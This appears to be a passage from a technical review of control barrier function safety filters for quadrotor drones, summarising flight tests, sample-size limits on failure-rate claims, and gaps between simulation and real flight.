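Recent flight tests cover more difficult manoeuvres. Steering around a pillar, for example, requires a barrier that accounts for tilt. The rotors' torque directly affects the second derivative of tilt, and tilt determines horizontal acceleration, so the torque first appears in the fourth derivative of horizontal position. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes this chain of derivatives in the barrier condition.

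In three real flights, the drone's reference path was a 5.5 m straight line through an area with nine cylindrical obstacles, four of which blocked the line. The filter ran on the drone's own computer at 250 Hz and steered the drone sideways around the obstacles. This shows that a filter based on the full dynamics is fast enough for flight, although the drone got its state from a motion-capture system.

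*Policy Library CBF* (2026) handles moving obstacles by simulating several fallback policies in parallel. Its prediction model includes motor delay. Leaving out this delay had ruined the learned policy of Kunapuli and colleagues. In two flights with 10 and 12 moving obstacles, the quadrotor reached 11 waypoints. The obstacles were virtual, and the filter received their positions and velocities directly. The flights therefore tested the filter on a real drone's motion, but did not test obstacle detection or the effect of turbulence from another drone.

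A filter can also estimate disturbances in flight instead of relying on a fixed bound. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) compares recent measurements with predictions for 250,000 possible horizontal forces. In the wind tests, these forces were up to 0.2 N along each axis, about three quarters of the weight of a 27 g drone. A Crazyflie 2.1 had to avoid a circular obstacle, first in wind and then with a payload swinging from a rope. The filter kept the drone safe with the payload attached. The researchers then cut the rope in flight to change the dynamics abruptly.

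These flights used the best-fitting force and fewer barrier constraints, which saves computation. The tests therefore show how well the estimate adapts, but they do not establish safety for every force that might fit the measurements.

### Five flights in a motion-capture room

One violation by the single-barrier filter is enough to show that the continuous-time guarantee did not hold in that implementation. Five flights per filter are also enough to detect a difference in the input's rate of change as large as that between 30.26 and 6.18, since the drone, the controller and the starting point were the same.

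Small samples are much less informative about rare failures. After five independent flights without a violation, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% per flight, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 flights without a failure. At 15 seconds each, that is about 75 minutes of flying, which is feasible for a laboratory. Teetaert and colleagues made 210 flights just to validate their simulator. The result would still apply only to the conditions tested, and flights from one starting point in still air cover very few conditions.

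Motion capture also removes a major source of error, because the system in Toronto's flight arena locates a drone to within millimetres. Outdoors, a position estimate could be wrong by 10 cm, and a filter with no margin for this could let the drone fly up to 10 cm past the limit while its estimated position stays inside.

A learned policy can be much less safe on a real drone than in simulation, even when the drone's position is known accurately. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), a policy trained to copy an MPC controller avoided the obstacles in 41% of simulated flights but only 25% of real ones. When the researchers restarted the simulation from just before a real collision, the same policy avoided the obstacle, so they attribute the crash to differences between the simulator and the real world. A policy trained with deliberate disturbances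 was about as safe on the real drone as in simulation.

For their final flights in *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used six Crazyflies without motion capture. The drones flew indoors and outdoors at up to 2 m/s, using low-resolution distance sensors and radio messages from their neighbours. Each ran its policy on a 168 MHz processor with 192 KB of memory. A barrier filter would have needed frequent updates and the exact positions and shapes of the obstacles, so Chiu and colleagues used barrier functions only to shape the reward during training. The flight conditions were more realistic than those in the filter studies, but nothing checked the policy's commands before they reached the motors.
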